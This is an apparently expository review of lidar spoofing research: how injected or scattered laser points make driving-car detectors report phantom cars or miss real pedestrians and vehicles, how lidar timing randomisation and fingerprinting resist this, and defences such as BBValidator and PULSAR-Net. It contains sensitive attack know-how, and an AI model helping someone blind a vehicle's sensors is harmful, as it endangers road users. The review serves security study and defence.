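In simulation, PointPillars reported the false car in every scan at distances from 11 to 21 metres, and a version of SECOND did about as badly. In a physical test with a stationary lidar, both detectors reported the false car in at least 98% of scans at 10 metres. Only PointPillars still reported it at 15 metres, and neither did at 5 metres. The researchers counted any detection with a confidence above 0.1, which is a low threshold but the default in their software. PointRCNN, which needs object points to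 propose a box, never reported a false car.

The cause seems to lie in the training data. KITTI's labellers also had camera images, and they drew boxes around cars that the lidar had barely measured. Of 28,242 car boxes, 2,820 contain ten points or fewer and 332 contain none. A network trained on these labels can learn to treat a gap in the lidar points from the road as a sign of a car. Experiments by Kobayashi and colleagues support this explanation. The attack failed against versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes or on a dataset from Lyft, where labelled objects must contain lidar points. When they relabelled KITTI by a similar rule and retrained the detector, the attack became much less effective.

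This qualifies Sun's conclusion. A detector may well learn that a shadow is one more feature that tends to accompany a car, but it does not learn that a solid object must cast a shadow or that every shadow is cast by an object.

The proposed defence, BBValidator, counts the points inside each box, leaving out a thin layer at the bottom that may belong to the road, and discards boxes with too few. With suitable settings, it removed the false car from all 111 scans on which the attack had worked. PointPillars' AP on KITTI stayed within 0.02 of its original 77.29%. But such a filter can also discard a real car that returns very few points. In a test that combined lidar with a camera, stricter settings sometimes made the lidar's detector miss real vehicles, which only the camera's detector still reported.

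## Injected, randomised and removed points across nine lidars, 2024

The false cars in the last two sections came from experiments with a single lidar, the VLP-16, or from models based on it. The VLP-16 fires in a regular pattern that an outsider can predict, but newer lidars often don't. In a study presented at a security conference in 2024, Sato and colleagues measured nine commercial lidars and used the results to build a mathematical model of how false and displaced points behave. They applied the model to five detector designs, and to versions of one of them, PointPillars, trained on five different datasets. Their experiments make it possible to compare how much the outcome depends on the sensor, the detector's design and its training data.

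### What newer lidars do differently

Three of the nine lidars date from 2016 and 2017. The other six, from 2019 to 2021, have their receiver and electronics on a single chip, which makes more complex signal processing practical. Five of these six randomise the timing of their shots, and the sixth appears to fingerprint its pulses. Four of the nine lidars fire 2 to 32 beams at once.

Each of these features makes it harder for an attacker to draw a chosen shape in the point cloud. A lidar calculates distance from the time since it fired, so an attacker who can't predict when it will fire can't choose where a false point appears. A timing error of 100 nanoseconds moves the point by 15 metres. Fingerprinting makes the lidar reject most light that lacks its mark. When several beams fire together, an outside flash gives all of them the same distance, so the attacker can't place their false points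 individually. The VLP-16 has none of these features, which is why it was the only lidar whose point cloud showed a chosen pattern.

Even without that control, outside light can randomise the points. When the team tried this indoors on one of the lidars that use timing randomisation, the outline of the laboratory disappeared from the point cloud.

Sato and colleagues could not buy the lidars that Waymo builds for its own robotaxis, so the nine do not include them. According to the conference slides, they reported their findings to seven lidar suppliers and three self-driving companies, and five of the ten were investigating.

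### A model of where false points land

The team wanted to test far more combinations of sensor and detector than anyone could set up with a real laser, so they put the measured errors into a formula. It starts from the full set of points that a car would return. To represent fingerprinting, the model keeps only a random selection of them. Each remaining point then moves:

$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + \left(\delta^{\text{time}}_{ij} + \delta^{\text{inner}}_{ij} + \delta^{\text{inter}}\right) g(x_{ij}), \qquad g(x) = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

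Here $x_{ij}$ is the intended position of the point at vertical angle $i$ and horizontal angle $j$, and $g$ is the direction from the lidar to that point. The bracket is a distance in metres, so a point can only move nearer or farther along its line of sight. The three errors have different effects on the shape of the false car:

- $\delta^{\text{time}}_{ij}$ comes from the lidar's timing randomisation. It differs from point to point and can be many metres.
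- $\delta^{\text{inner}}_{ij}$ is a small inaccuracy within one scan, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. It roughens the surface.
- $\delta^{\text{inter}}$ is the same for every point in a scan, with a standard deviation of 35 centimetres. The whole car jumps back and forth between scans but keeps its shape.

Two neighbouring points on a car might both be 10 metres away. If the timing error is 7 metres for one and −4 metres for the other, and the remaining errors are −0.1 and 0.3 metres for the first and 0.1 and 0.3 metres for the second, the points end up at 17.2 and 6.4 metres. Without the timing error, they would be at 10.2 and 10.4 metres, and the car would still be recognisable.

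Hallyburton and colleagues had added random errors along the car's forward, sideways and vertical axes. A timing error cannot move a point sideways, and their forward and vertical errors were also much larger than those Sato's team measured. The older model therefore underestimated the success of injection.

The timing errors in the new model are about twice as large as the team's measurements imply. For the lidar with the least randomisation, a standard deviation of 5 nanoseconds corresponds to 0.75 metres, but the model uses 1.5 metres. The other four lidars show the same factor of two. The results are still informative about how detectors respond to a given amount of scatter, but they probably overstate how much scatter these lidars produce.

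### Injection against five designs

The team placed a false car in front of the self-driving car in a KITTI scene, at 15 distances from 0 metres (bumper to bumper) to 14 metres. An injection succeeded if the detector reported an object whose box overlapped the false car's position at all (IoU above zero).

The table gives success rates, in per cent, for detectors trained on KITTI. Part-A² is another voxel detector. Timing errors follow a bell-shaped distribution in the first two randomised rows and are spread evenly over a range in the other three.

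| Timing randomisation | PointPillars | SECOND | Part-A² | 3DSSD | PV-RCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 80 | 93 | 97 |
| Standard deviation 1.5 m | 2 | 54 | 41 | 7 | 24 |
| Standard deviation 7.5 m | 0 | 24 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| Up to 45 m either way | 39 | 35 | 21 | 30 | 17 |
| Up to 58 m either way | 47 | 38 | 21 | 28 | 23 |
| Up to 191 m either way | 60 | 21 | 20 | 8 | 43 |
| Average with randomisation | 30 | 34 | 23 | 16 | 21 |

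Without randomisation, all five designs accepted the false car in at least 80% of trials, as expected, since it was a complete copy of a real one. With randomisation, their average acceptance rates fell to between 16% and 34%. The designs differed most at the smallest amount of scatter, where SECOND accepted more than half of the false cars and PointPillars almost none, although both sort points into a grid.

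Fingerprinting was much less effective against injection. When the team thinned the false car to about as many points as the fingerprinting lidar had let through, without scattering them, the attack's success rate fell by only 3% on average. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that detectors accept sparse clusters as cars even at close range.

Adding thinning to randomisation lowered the average attack success rate from 34% to 20% for SECOND, but raised it from 30% to 38% for PointPillars and from 21% to 41% for PV-RCNN. It is odd that a second protection would make PV-RCNN about twice as easy to fool, but Sato and colleagues conclude only that today's fingerprinting adds little to randomisation.

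### When more scatter means more false cars

The PointPillars column has a similar oddity. As the scatter grows, the success rate falls from 2% to 0%, then rises to 39%, 47% and 60%. The rate for PV-RCNN also drops to zero and rises again, as does the rate for the version of PointPillars trained on Waymo's data (26%, 0%, 7%, 12% and 36%). SECOND and 3DSSD do worse in the middle of the range than at the far end. Yet Sato and colleagues write that more randomisation protects better, and recommend making it as large as possible.

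The rise is hard to explain by detectors recognising what is left of the car. About 26% of the points stay within 2.5 metres of where they belong when the standard deviation is 7.5 metres, but only 1.3% do when the points are spread evenly over 191 metres either way. A detector that depended on those points should report the false car less often as the spread widens.

Because the definition of success is lenient, a high success rate does not necessarily mean that the detector found anything shaped or placed like the intended car. Suppose the false car is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the detector reports a box of the same size 3.9 metres too far forward. Seen from above, the two overlap by 0.2 square metres out of a combined area of 15.8, giving an IoU of about 0.01. Under KITTI's criteria, this box would be a false positive elsewhere on the road, but here it counts as a successful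 injection.

Leniency can't be the whole explanation, though, because the rule is the same in every row. The cause can't be identified without knowing how often each detector puts a box in that place when there are no false points, and the paper reports neither this control nor the confidence threshold. A rate of 2% is impossible in 15 single trials, so the team must have drawn the random errors several times for each distance, but the paper does not give the number of draws. The distribution of the errors also changes from bell-shaped to uniform between the second and third levels of scatter, so the rows differ in more than the size of the errors.

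The 60% could still cause harm, because the planner may brake for a box a few metres ahead in the car's lane even if the box is not in the intended place. There is strong evidence for using some randomisation but not for maximising it, so a manufacturer would do better to test several amounts with the detector that will use the lidar.

### One design, five training sets

Injection success rates appear to differ much less between detector designs than between training sets. This table gives the rates for PointPillars alone, in per cent, again averaged over the five levels of randomisation. The Apollo version was trained on Baidu's private data.

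| Training data | No randomisation | With randomisation | With randomisation and thinning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 88 | 10 | 5 |
| Waymo | 100 | 16 | 33 |
| KITTI | 100 | 30 | 38 |
| Lyft | 100 | 90 | 85 |
| nuScenes | 100 | 100 | 92 |

The averages for the five designs span 18 percentage points, and those for the five training sets span 90. The same feature in one of the newer lidars could give a buyer strong protection or none, depending on the detector's training data. The version trained on nuScenes detected the false car every time, even with errors of up to 191 metres.

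Sato and colleagues point to another test to explain this. When they thinned an unscattered car to ten random points, the versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes still detected it every time. By comparison, *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a set of roadside recordings for testing detectors, excludes every object with fewer than 40 points because its size, position and heading could not be determined reliably from a single scan.

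A detector that needs only ten points to report a car can still detect a real one that has lost most of its points. In the removal tests, the versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes resisted better than those trained on Waymo's or Apollo's data, though they had resisted injection less well. Sato and colleagues suggest that each dataset leads the detector to a different balance between false positives and false negatives in difficult cases.

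The density of the training scans may be part of the reason. *GBlobs* (Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2025) gives about 25,000 points per scan for nuScenes, 118,000 for KITTI and 160,000 for Waymo, and notes that such differences bias detectors towards their own training data. A detector trained on nuScenes has had to find many cars from only a few points each. But Lyft doesn't fit this explanation. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) lists a roof lidar with 40 or 64 beams and two bumper lidars for Lyft, compared with a single 32-beam lidar for nuScenes.

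The comparison also put four of the five versions at a disadvantage, because they were tested on KITTI scans, which differed from their training data. When Wang and colleagues tested PointRCNN on KITTI's cars of moderate difficulty, its AP was 68.9% after training on KITTI, but 34.3% after training on Lyft, 13.2% after training on Waymo and 10.7% after training on nuScenes. The main cause was that cars in the other datasets are larger, so the boxes came out the wrong size. Sato's rule requires only some overlap, so a box of the wrong size can still count. Poor transfer alone also does not explain the order of the injection table, because Waymo and nuScenes transfer about equally badly to KITTI but are near opposite ends of the table.

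The five versions' confidence thresholds are unreported. If they differed, they could also explain some of the apparent effect of the training data, because lowering a detector's threshold produces the same trade-off.

Resistance to one kind of false car also does not ensure resistance to another. Kobayashi and colleagues found that their empty patches in the road made PointPillars report false cars when it was trained on KITTI, but not when it was trained on nuScenes or Lyft. A detector that needs at least a few points to report a car can still report a false one from only ten.

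### Scattering the points of a real car

For object removal, the model gives each point a chance of being displaced:

$$x'_{ij} = \begin{cases} \xi\, g(x_{ij}) & \text{with probability } p_j \\ x_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The probability $p_j$ depends only on the horizontal direction $j$. In the team's measurements on the VLP-16, it was close to 1 in the middle of the affected area and fell off towards both sides, whatever the point's height or distance. A random distance $\xi$ replaces the original distance of a displaced point. If the new distance is below the lidar's minimum range or above its maximum, the point is lost. If a car returns 1,000 points from a direction where $p_j$ is 0.95, an average of 50 stay in place. Where $p_j$ is 0.4, an average of 600 stay, and the detector has a much better chance of finding the car.

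The team reused the 15 distances from the injection test. A removal succeeded only if no detected box overlapped the real car, so even a badly misplaced box counted as a detection if it overlapped the car slightly. In the injection test, any overlap had counted as a success for the attack. Counting any overlap therefore tends to make injection look easier and removal look harder than a stricter rule would.

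Compared with the VLP-16, the success rate of removal was 35% lower on average for a lidar with timing randomisation and 63% lower for the one with fingerprinting. Fingerprinting had reduced injection by only 3%. It lets few false measurements through, but detectors can mistake even a sparse cluster of points for a car. Replacing the same number of a real car's points leaves nearly all of the car in place. Even with fingerprinting, up to 32% of removals succeeded, with the highest rate for the Apollo version.

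The team also tried point removal on real vehicles outdoors. Apollo's detector missed all five cars in front of the lidar in each of 100 scans recorded over a little more than ten seconds.

The detectors that seemed to resist removal did worse on a stricter measure. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* simulated randomised points across the 90° in front of the car and measured mAP for the objects there. PointPillars fell from 69.9% to zero when trained on nuScenes and from 57.5% to zero when trained on KITTI. PV-RCNN and CenterPoint, a detector that looks for the centres of objects, also fell to zero. These results do not contradict Sato's, because the simulations differ and mAP penalises false boxes as well as missed cars. But a detector that counts as resisting removal because one of its boxes touches the car may still give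 the planner nothing it can use.

### Collisions in simulation

A missed car does not always lead to a crash, because the tracker can retain the car's track and the car may reappear in the next scan. Sato and colleagues therefore connected Apollo 7.0 to LGSVL, a driving simulator. The simulated car approached a sedan from 200 metres away, reached 40 kilometres an hour and held that speed. Once the gap shrank to a set distance, the program began to displace the sedan's points according to the removal model. The team ran ten trials for each combination of sensor and distance, varying the starting positions by up to a metre.

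Without interference, the car stopped in time in every trial. The table gives the number of collisions in ten trials with randomised points, for lidars with different features.

| Gap when interference began | None of the features | Simultaneous firing | Timing randomisation | Fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 m | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 m | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The gap matters because the car detects the sedan until the interference begins. From 40 kilometres an hour, hard braking at 6 metres per second squared takes about 10 metres. A car that is going to stop must already be braking at that distance, so losing the sedan there made little difference. At 20 metres there was still room to stop, but Apollo did not keep braking for an object it could no longer detect. In one trial with timing randomisation, it briefly detected the sedan again shortly before the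 crash, then lost it.

The sensors rank differently in the detector tests and the simulation. Timing randomisation cut the rate of successful removals by about a third at the detector but prevented hardly any collisions in simulation. Fingerprinting still allowed up to 32% of removals at the detector, but none of its 70 simulated trials, across seven distances, ended in a collision. Sato and colleagues think the removals were too infrequent to make the tracker lose the sedan. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If each scan independently had a 32% chance of missing the car, five misses in a row would happen about 0.3% of the time. Successive scans resemble each other, so long runs of misses would be more common in practice.

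With only ten trials per setting, zero collisions is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 26%, using the usual 95% limit. Pooling all 70 trials lowers the limit to about 4%, but only if the trials are independent and distance makes no difference. All the trials used the same situation, a single sedan at a fixed speed, and the program applied the interference without having to aim at a moving sensor.

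### What the protections cost

Sato and colleagues rate timing randomisation as highly effective against both injection and removal. They strongly recommend it for future lidars because it poses no risk to eyes, adds little delay and doesn't reduce range. Their case is convincing for injection, at least with detectors like Apollo's. For removal, their own simulation is evidence against it, since the lidar with timing randomisation led to about as many collisions as the unprotected one.

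Fingerprinting did better there but is expensive. To make the mark harder to imitate, a lidar can send more pulses for each measurement, but eye safety limits the total power. With $N$ pulses, each gets $1/N$ of the power, and because the echo weakens with the square of the distance, the range falls to about

$$R_N = \frac{R_1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

A lidar that reaches 200 metres with one pulse would reach 141 with two and 100 with four. The extra pulses also add some delay. Sato and colleagues suggest looking for complex codes that need few pulses, or using a wavelength that the eye tolerates better.

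The good result for fingerprinting also applies only to the interference tested. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reported removing objects even from lidars with fingerprinting, and later researchers consider a fingerprint based on timing alone insufficient.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, added pulse strength to the fingerprint. Their chip is designed to send two pulses per measurement and to randomly vary both the interval between them and the ratio of their strengths. It accepts a returning pair only if both the interval and the ratio are close enough to those it sent, so it rejects light that happens to match only the interval. The ratio stays the same when the pulses return because both hit the same surface and weaken by the same factor.

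With a pedestrian 40 metres away and outside light aimed at the sensor, the method kept 73% of the measurements, compared with none without it. That is probably enough to detect a pedestrian, since thinning the point clouds did little harm to the detectors in the KITTI-C tests. However, the team scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, rather than live on the chip. They also worked indoors, with a prototype that could measure bright surfaces up to 120 metres away but dark ones only up to 50. They attribute this limit to the optics of the test setup.

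### Recovering the real echo

Once the points are scattered, ordinary filters are of little use because they can delete isolated points but cannot restore the car's original ones. The car's real echo still reaches the lidar, but it is weaker than the outside light, and the lidar normally keeps only the strongest peak and discards the rest of the signal.

PULSAR-Net, the defence proposed in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, works on the complete signal. It relies on simultaneous firing, which Sato and colleagues had rated as useless against removal. Outside light looks the same in every receiver listening at that moment, whereas real echoes differ with the objects they come from. A neural network labels each part of the signal as background, real echo or outside light. The program then deletes the outside light and takes the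 highest remaining peak as the point.

Without a defence, only about 3% of the points in the affected area of simulated scans based on nuScenes were within half a metre of their true distance. PULSAR-Net raised this to 68% with one beam at a time and to 83% with four simultaneous beams. PointPillars' detection score also recovered to 64% to 66% mAP, compared with its original 69.9%.

The team then tested a specially built lidar that outputs the complete signal, in real scenes with the sensor stationary. The interfering light lowered all three detectors to an mAP of 0.1% or less. With PULSAR-Net, all three scored slightly higher than they had without interference; PointPillars, for example, reached 49.8%, against 49.7%. PULSAR-Net processes about 32 scans a second, which is fast enough for driving, but it does so on a top-end desktop graphics card. It also needs lidars that output the complete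 signal, which most now discard.

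## Spoofing a moving vehicle, 2025

An attacker on a real road would have to keep light aimed at a moving sensor, which the 2024 simulations did not test. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues were the first to do this with a vehicle going faster than 5 kilometres an hour and, in separate tests, with one controlled by driving software.

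### A pedestrian beside the lane

The team rented a flat, straight private road. A licensed driver drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian, who stood 2 metres to the side of the lane for safety, while the team interfered with the lidar from the roadside. They made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 kilometres an hour. They scored the point clouds starting when the car was 70 metres away, by which point it had reached its test speed, and pooled the four runs at each speed in 10-metre intervals. They counted a removal as successful when the detector did not report the pedestrian.

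The first lidar was a newer model whose manufacturer also publishes a detector for it. The team set the detector's confidence threshold so that it found the pedestrian about 90% of the time without interference. At 60 kilometres an hour, the attack success rate was 100% from 70 metres down to 30. Between 30 and 20 metres, it was 96% at that speed and 97% to 100% at the five lower speeds. The attack therefore still worked on a road, and driving faster did not prevent it.

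The 96% success rate is probably based on few scans. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car covers 10 metres in 0.6 seconds. At ten scans a second, four runs would give only 24 scans, and 23 successes out of 24 is 96%. The 95% lower confidence limit would then be about 82%, with further uncertainty because neighbouring scans are not independent. However, a much lower rate is unlikely, because results were similar at lower speeds, where each stretch contains more scans.

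### How many points had to disappear

The team also measured what share of the pedestrian's points vanished, compared with scans from the same place without interference. They concluded that at least 95% had to vanish before the detector reliably missed the pedestrian. Between 20 and 30 metres, 97% to 100% of the points vanished, and the detector missed the pedestrian in at least 96% of scans. Between 10 and 20 metres, in the runs at 20 kilometres an hour, 90% vanished, and the detector still found the pedestrian about a quarter of the time.

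This agrees with the earlier finding that thinning a point cloud does detectors little harm. But 95% is a rough figure, because an average of 90% can combine scans that lost everything with scans that lost much less. The threshold should also depend on distance. A pedestrian who returns 400 points at 10 metres returns about 16 at 50 metres, so losing 95% leaves 20 points at 10 metres and less than one at 50.

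The effect weakened at distances under 20 metres. *LiDARセキュリティ最前線(2025年)* (2025), lecture slides from Yoshioka Lab, one of the groups involved, attributes this to the angle between car and roadside changing faster as the car gets close. However, in the last 10 metres the detector missed the pedestrian in 85% of scans at 60 kilometres an hour and only 59% at 10. If the changing angle were the whole explanation, the effect should have been weaker at the higher speed.

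### Why 20 metres matters

Sato and colleagues take 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 kilometres an hour, from a table published by the government of Queensland. It leaves out the time a driver or a computer needs to react. The full stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t_r$ the reaction time and $a$ the rate of braking. At 60 kilometres an hour, or 16.7 metres a second, stopping in 20 metres takes braking at 6.9 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. If the software needs half a second to react, the car travels another 8.3 metres first, so it must detect the pedestrian at least 28 metres away.

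Leaving out the reaction time understates the danger. If the car first detected the pedestrian at 15 metres, it would have less than 7 metres left for braking and would reach the pedestrian at about 49 kilometres an hour. However, the experiment measured only missed detections. No planner was running, and one might not have braked for a pedestrian standing beside the lane.

### The lidar with fingerprinting

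The second lidar had pulse fingerprinting, the protection that had prevented every simulated collision in 2024. The team attacked it with a modified form of interference and ran the version of PointPillars included in Apollo 6.0. At 60 kilometres an hour, they reported attack success rates of 100% beyond 40 metres, 87% between 30 and 40 metres, and 50% between 20 and 30 metres.

These rates mean little unless compared with the runs without interference, because this detector often missed the pedestrian in those runs too. The next table shows the percentage of scans in which each detector missed the pedestrian. The columns with interference are for 60 kilometres an hour, while the paper gives one set of results without interference for all speeds.

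| Distance to pedestrian | First lidar, no interference | First lidar, interference | Fingerprinting lidar, no interference | Fingerprinting lidar, interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 50 | 85 | 68 | 27 |
| 10–20 m | 0 | 85 | 50 | 72 |
| 20–30 m | 0 | 96 | 51 | 50 |
| 30–40 m | 0 | 100 | 47 | 87 |
| 40–50 m | 11 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 50–60 m | 6 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 60–70 m | 24 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

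A simple correction gives the share of detections that the interference cost:

$$e = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{1 - m_0}$$

Here $m_1$ is the share of scans with a missed pedestrian under interference and $m_0$ is the share without it. For the first lidar between 20 and 30 metres, $m_0$ is zero, so $e$ is the full 96%. For the fingerprinting lidar, $e$ is 100% beyond 40 metres and about 75% between 30 and 40. Between 20 and 30 metres, $e$ is slightly below zero because the detector found the pedestrian 49% of the time without interference and 50% of the time with it. The "success" at that range therefore shows no added effect from the interference. This holds at all six speeds.

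Sato and colleagues attribute the drop at 20 metres to a limitation of their equipment that they expect can be fixed. They may be right, but their measurements don't show any effect at the distance they consider critical. The 96% figure in the paper's abstract applies only to the first lidar, although it comes soon after a description of the attack on fingerprinting.

Without interference, pedestrian detection fell from 100% beyond 50 metres to 32% within 10 metres, even though a pedestrian returns more points as the car approaches. At that close range, the detector also did much better with interference than without it. Interference is unlikely to help a detector, so the two sets of runs probably differed in some other way. Such a difference could also hide a small effect between 20 and 30 metres, so that comparison is less certain too.

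The interference was more effective when the sensor was stationary. In an outdoor test, a different lidar with fingerprinting lost a car 12 metres away in 98% of scans over 15 seconds. The team also measured indoors how many points vanished as the affected area widened. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for lidar perception under attack, takes its removal rates from those measurements. The road results suggest that such rates may overstate how many points a moving lidar with fingerprinting loses at close range.

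### A phantom wall and an inflatable car

For object injection at 60 kilometres an hour, the team used an older lidar with a predictable firing pattern, because timing randomisation defeats this kind of attack. They placed a false wall at a fixed point on the road ahead, and it had the most points when the car was 20 to 40 metres away. Sato and colleagues write that hard braking would be inevitable, but they only counted the points and did not report whether a detector recognised them as an obstacle. They also point out that object removal has to last for many scans in a row, whereas a false obstacle may cause hard braking even if it appears in only a few.

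They then tested a small self-driving development vehicle with the same older lidar, running Autoware.ai, an older version of the open-source Autoware system. In the removal test, it drove towards an inflatable car the size of an SUV at up to 5 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the team considered safe for the facilities. Without interference, the vehicle switched to its object-following mode and stopped 7 metres short. With interference, it stayed in its forward-driving mode and hit the inflatable car.

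The low speed makes this result more informative in one respect, because the vehicle had many chances to detect the obstacle and stop but never did. At 5 kilometres an hour, it could brake to a stop in less than 20 centimetres, and covering the last 7 metres takes about five seconds, or some 50 scans. However, a slow vehicle is also easier to keep in view from the roadside, so the crash is weak evidence of what would happen at 60 kilometres an hour.

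In the injection test, the vehicle drove at up to 15 kilometres an hour, the most the site allowed. It stopped in front of a false wall and stayed stopped as long as the attack continued. The result confirms on a real vehicle what Cao and colleagues found in Apollo's simulator in 2019, when a false obstacle kept a car stopped at a green light. The paper doesn't give the number of runs for either test.

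In both tests, this version of Autoware found obstacles by Euclidean clustering, not with a neural network. Euclidean clustering is a geometric method that links points lying close together and treats each large enough group as an object. It therefore detects a false wall if enough spoofed points lie close together, and misses a real car if the car's remaining points are too few or too far apart to form a group. A neural detector might instead reject a wall that resembles nothing in its training data, or recognise a car from a few surviving points.

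Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Sensor-Fusion-Vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems against LiDAR attacks*, filled part of this gap in simulation. They deleted points from simulated scans with the probabilities measured on the road, then fed the scans to Autoware Universe, a newer version that can use neural detectors. With CenterPoint and lidar alone, the car hit a parked vehicle in all five runs, and adding a camera did not prevent any of the collisions. Five collisions in five runs are compatible with a true collision rate as low as about 55%, and the runs repeated identical conditions. The short paper also gives no results for runs without deleted points, so it does not show that the simulated car normally stops.

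Sato and colleagues consider crashes at high speed "very likely to be feasible", based on combining results from separate experiments. At 60 kilometres an hour, a person was driving and a neural detector missed a pedestrian. At 5 kilometres an hour, software was driving, with a different lidar and no neural detector. The team did not test a vehicle under software control at high speed, which it attributes to the limits of its site. Each step in the argument is plausible, and the simulation supports combining the results, but how often a car would crash at 60 kilometres an hour remains unknown.

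### Detecting the scatter and slowing down

Sato and colleagues repeat their advice to strengthen the protections in newer lidars. They also recommend a countermeasure that needs no new sensor, in which the car checks whether its lidar is still usable and has a safe response ready if it isn't. They compare this with Tesla's cars, which show an alert when all three front cameras stop working properly.

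Interference that randomises points should be easy to notice because it leaves such an unusual pattern. On a real surface, neighbouring beams return similar distances, whereas randomised points have little order. The team suggests measuring this disorder with entropy, for which the standard formula is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of points in distance band $k$. Suppose a program divides the first 100 metres into ten bands. If 80% of the points in some direction fall in one band and 20% in another, $H$ is 0.72. If they are spread evenly over all ten, it is 3.32. Trees and heavy snow also scatter points, so a manufacturer would have to set the alarm level using data from both. Sato and colleagues did not test a program of this kind.

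Some of them later built a detector for the interference, which Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Lab to Road*. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* gives its success rate as at least 90%, even at cruising speed. According to Yoshioka Lab, the detector analyses the frequencies in the light signal before the lidar turns it into points, and outside light appears as a strong peak. This takes less computation than a neural network. Raising the threshold for an alarm reduced false alarms faster than it reduced correct detections, so the detector can be set to catch many attacks with few false alarms.

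An alarm is useful only if the car then responds safely. Sato and colleagues say the right response depends on the situation and remains an open problem, but they think slowing down would help, as it does for human drivers who are unsure what is ahead. Their results suggest the car would have time to stop. With the first lidar, the pedestrian went undetected from 70 metres away. A car at 60 kilometres an hour that detected the scatter within half a second could stop in the remaining 62 metres by braking at only 2.3 metres per second squared. But stopping in a motorway lane would also be dangerous, and false alarms would cause such stops even without an attacker.

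PULSAR-Net, the program that recovers real echoes from the complete light signal, could give the car some usable data while it slows down. In tests on a vehicle moving at up to 30.5 kilometres an hour, it allowed CenterPoint to detect 73% of the vehicles that interference had hidden, compared with 92% when the sensor stood still. The researchers could not repeat the drives without interference, so CenterPoint might have missed some of the other 27% anyway. They also did not separately analyse how often the program creates false objects during driving. Such objects could make a car brake unnecessarily.

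Before publishing, the team reported its findings to companies that use lidar for automated driving. According to the conference slides by Sato and colleagues, it notified five lidar suppliers and eight driving companies. One carmaker asked for more time before publication to investigate the impact. The team also noted that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have their own protections.

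## Simulated weather and sensor faults, checked against real snow

A self-driving car is far more likely to encounter snow than a spoofing attack, but it is hard to measure how much snow harms detection. Datasets recorded in bad weather usually come from different cities, cars and lidars than the training data, so the weather is only one possible reason a detector scores badly on them. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, avoided this problem by adding simulated corruptions to existing recordings.

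### How a corruption benchmark works

The researchers took validation scans from the widely used KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo datasets. They applied one simulated fault at a time, at five levels of severity, and compared each detector's AP with and without it. The scene is otherwise unchanged, so any change in AP comes from the fault. The damaged datasets are called KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. There are 27 faults: four kinds of weather, ten sensor faults, three effects of motion, eight changes to individual objects and two kinds of misalignment between lidar and camera. Some apply only to images, and KITTI-C omits three because KITTI lacks the necessary data.

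Some faults can be simulated with simple arithmetic. The program thins a point cloud by deleting 6% of the points at the mildest level and 30% at the harshest. It imitates inaccurate ranging by shifting every point at random by a typical distance of 2 to 10 centimetres.

Weather takes more physics. Fog weakens the light on its way out and again on its way back. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, a similar benchmark, write the strength of the remaining echo as

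$$i' = i\,e^{-2\alpha R}$$

where $i$ is the strength in clear air, $R$ the distance and $\alpha$ a measure of how thick the fog is. If $\alpha$ is 0.03 per metre, the echo from a car 20 metres away keeps 30% of its strength, and the echo from one 60 metres away keeps less than 3%. The droplets reflect light too. If their echo is stronger than what remains of the car's, the program moves the point into the fog.

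*LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) simulates snow in a similar way. Each flake in the beam returns its own echo, which depends on how much of the beam the flake covers and weakens with the square of its distance. The simulated lidar keeps only the strongest echo. Based on distance alone, an echo from 5 metres away is 100 times as strong as one from 50 metres. If a flake at 5 metres and a car at 50 metres reflect equally well, a flake that covers about 1% of the beam can therefore replace the car's point with a false one in mid-air. The simulation does not add snow to the car's surface.

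### Scoring the damage

Dong and colleagues average AP over all faults and severities, then calculate the share of the original score that the detector has lost, which they call relative corruption error (RCE):

$$\text{AP}_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\text{AP}_{c,s}, \qquad \text{RCE} = \frac{\text{AP}_{\text{clean}} - \text{AP}_{\text{cor}}}{\text{AP}_{\text{clean}}}$$

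Here $C$ is the set of faults and $\text{AP}_{c,s}$ is the AP under fault $c$ at severity $s$. The voxel detector SECOND has an AP of 81.59% for cars on undamaged KITTI scans. Its AP averages 70.45% over the 19 faults in KITTI-C that affect lidar, so its RCE is (81.59 − 70.45) / 81.59, or 13.7%.

That average counts all 19 faults equally, however often a car would meet them, so it doesn't describe any real drive. Simulated snow alone lowers SECOND's AP by 36%, while five of the other faults lower it by less than 2% each. A benchmark with more kinds of mild noise and fewer kinds of weather would make the same detector look more robust.

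RCE also ignores how good the detector was to begin with. On nuScenes-C, PointPillars has an RCE of 15.4% and CenterPoint 16.0%, so PointPillars appears slightly more robust. But its average score on damaged scans is 23.4% mAP, less than half of CenterPoint's 49.8%. Kong and colleagues avoid this by comparing each detector's errors with those of a fixed baseline, for which they chose CenterPoint:

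$$\text{CE} = \frac{\sum_{l}(1 - A_l)}{\sum_{l}(1 - B_l)}$$

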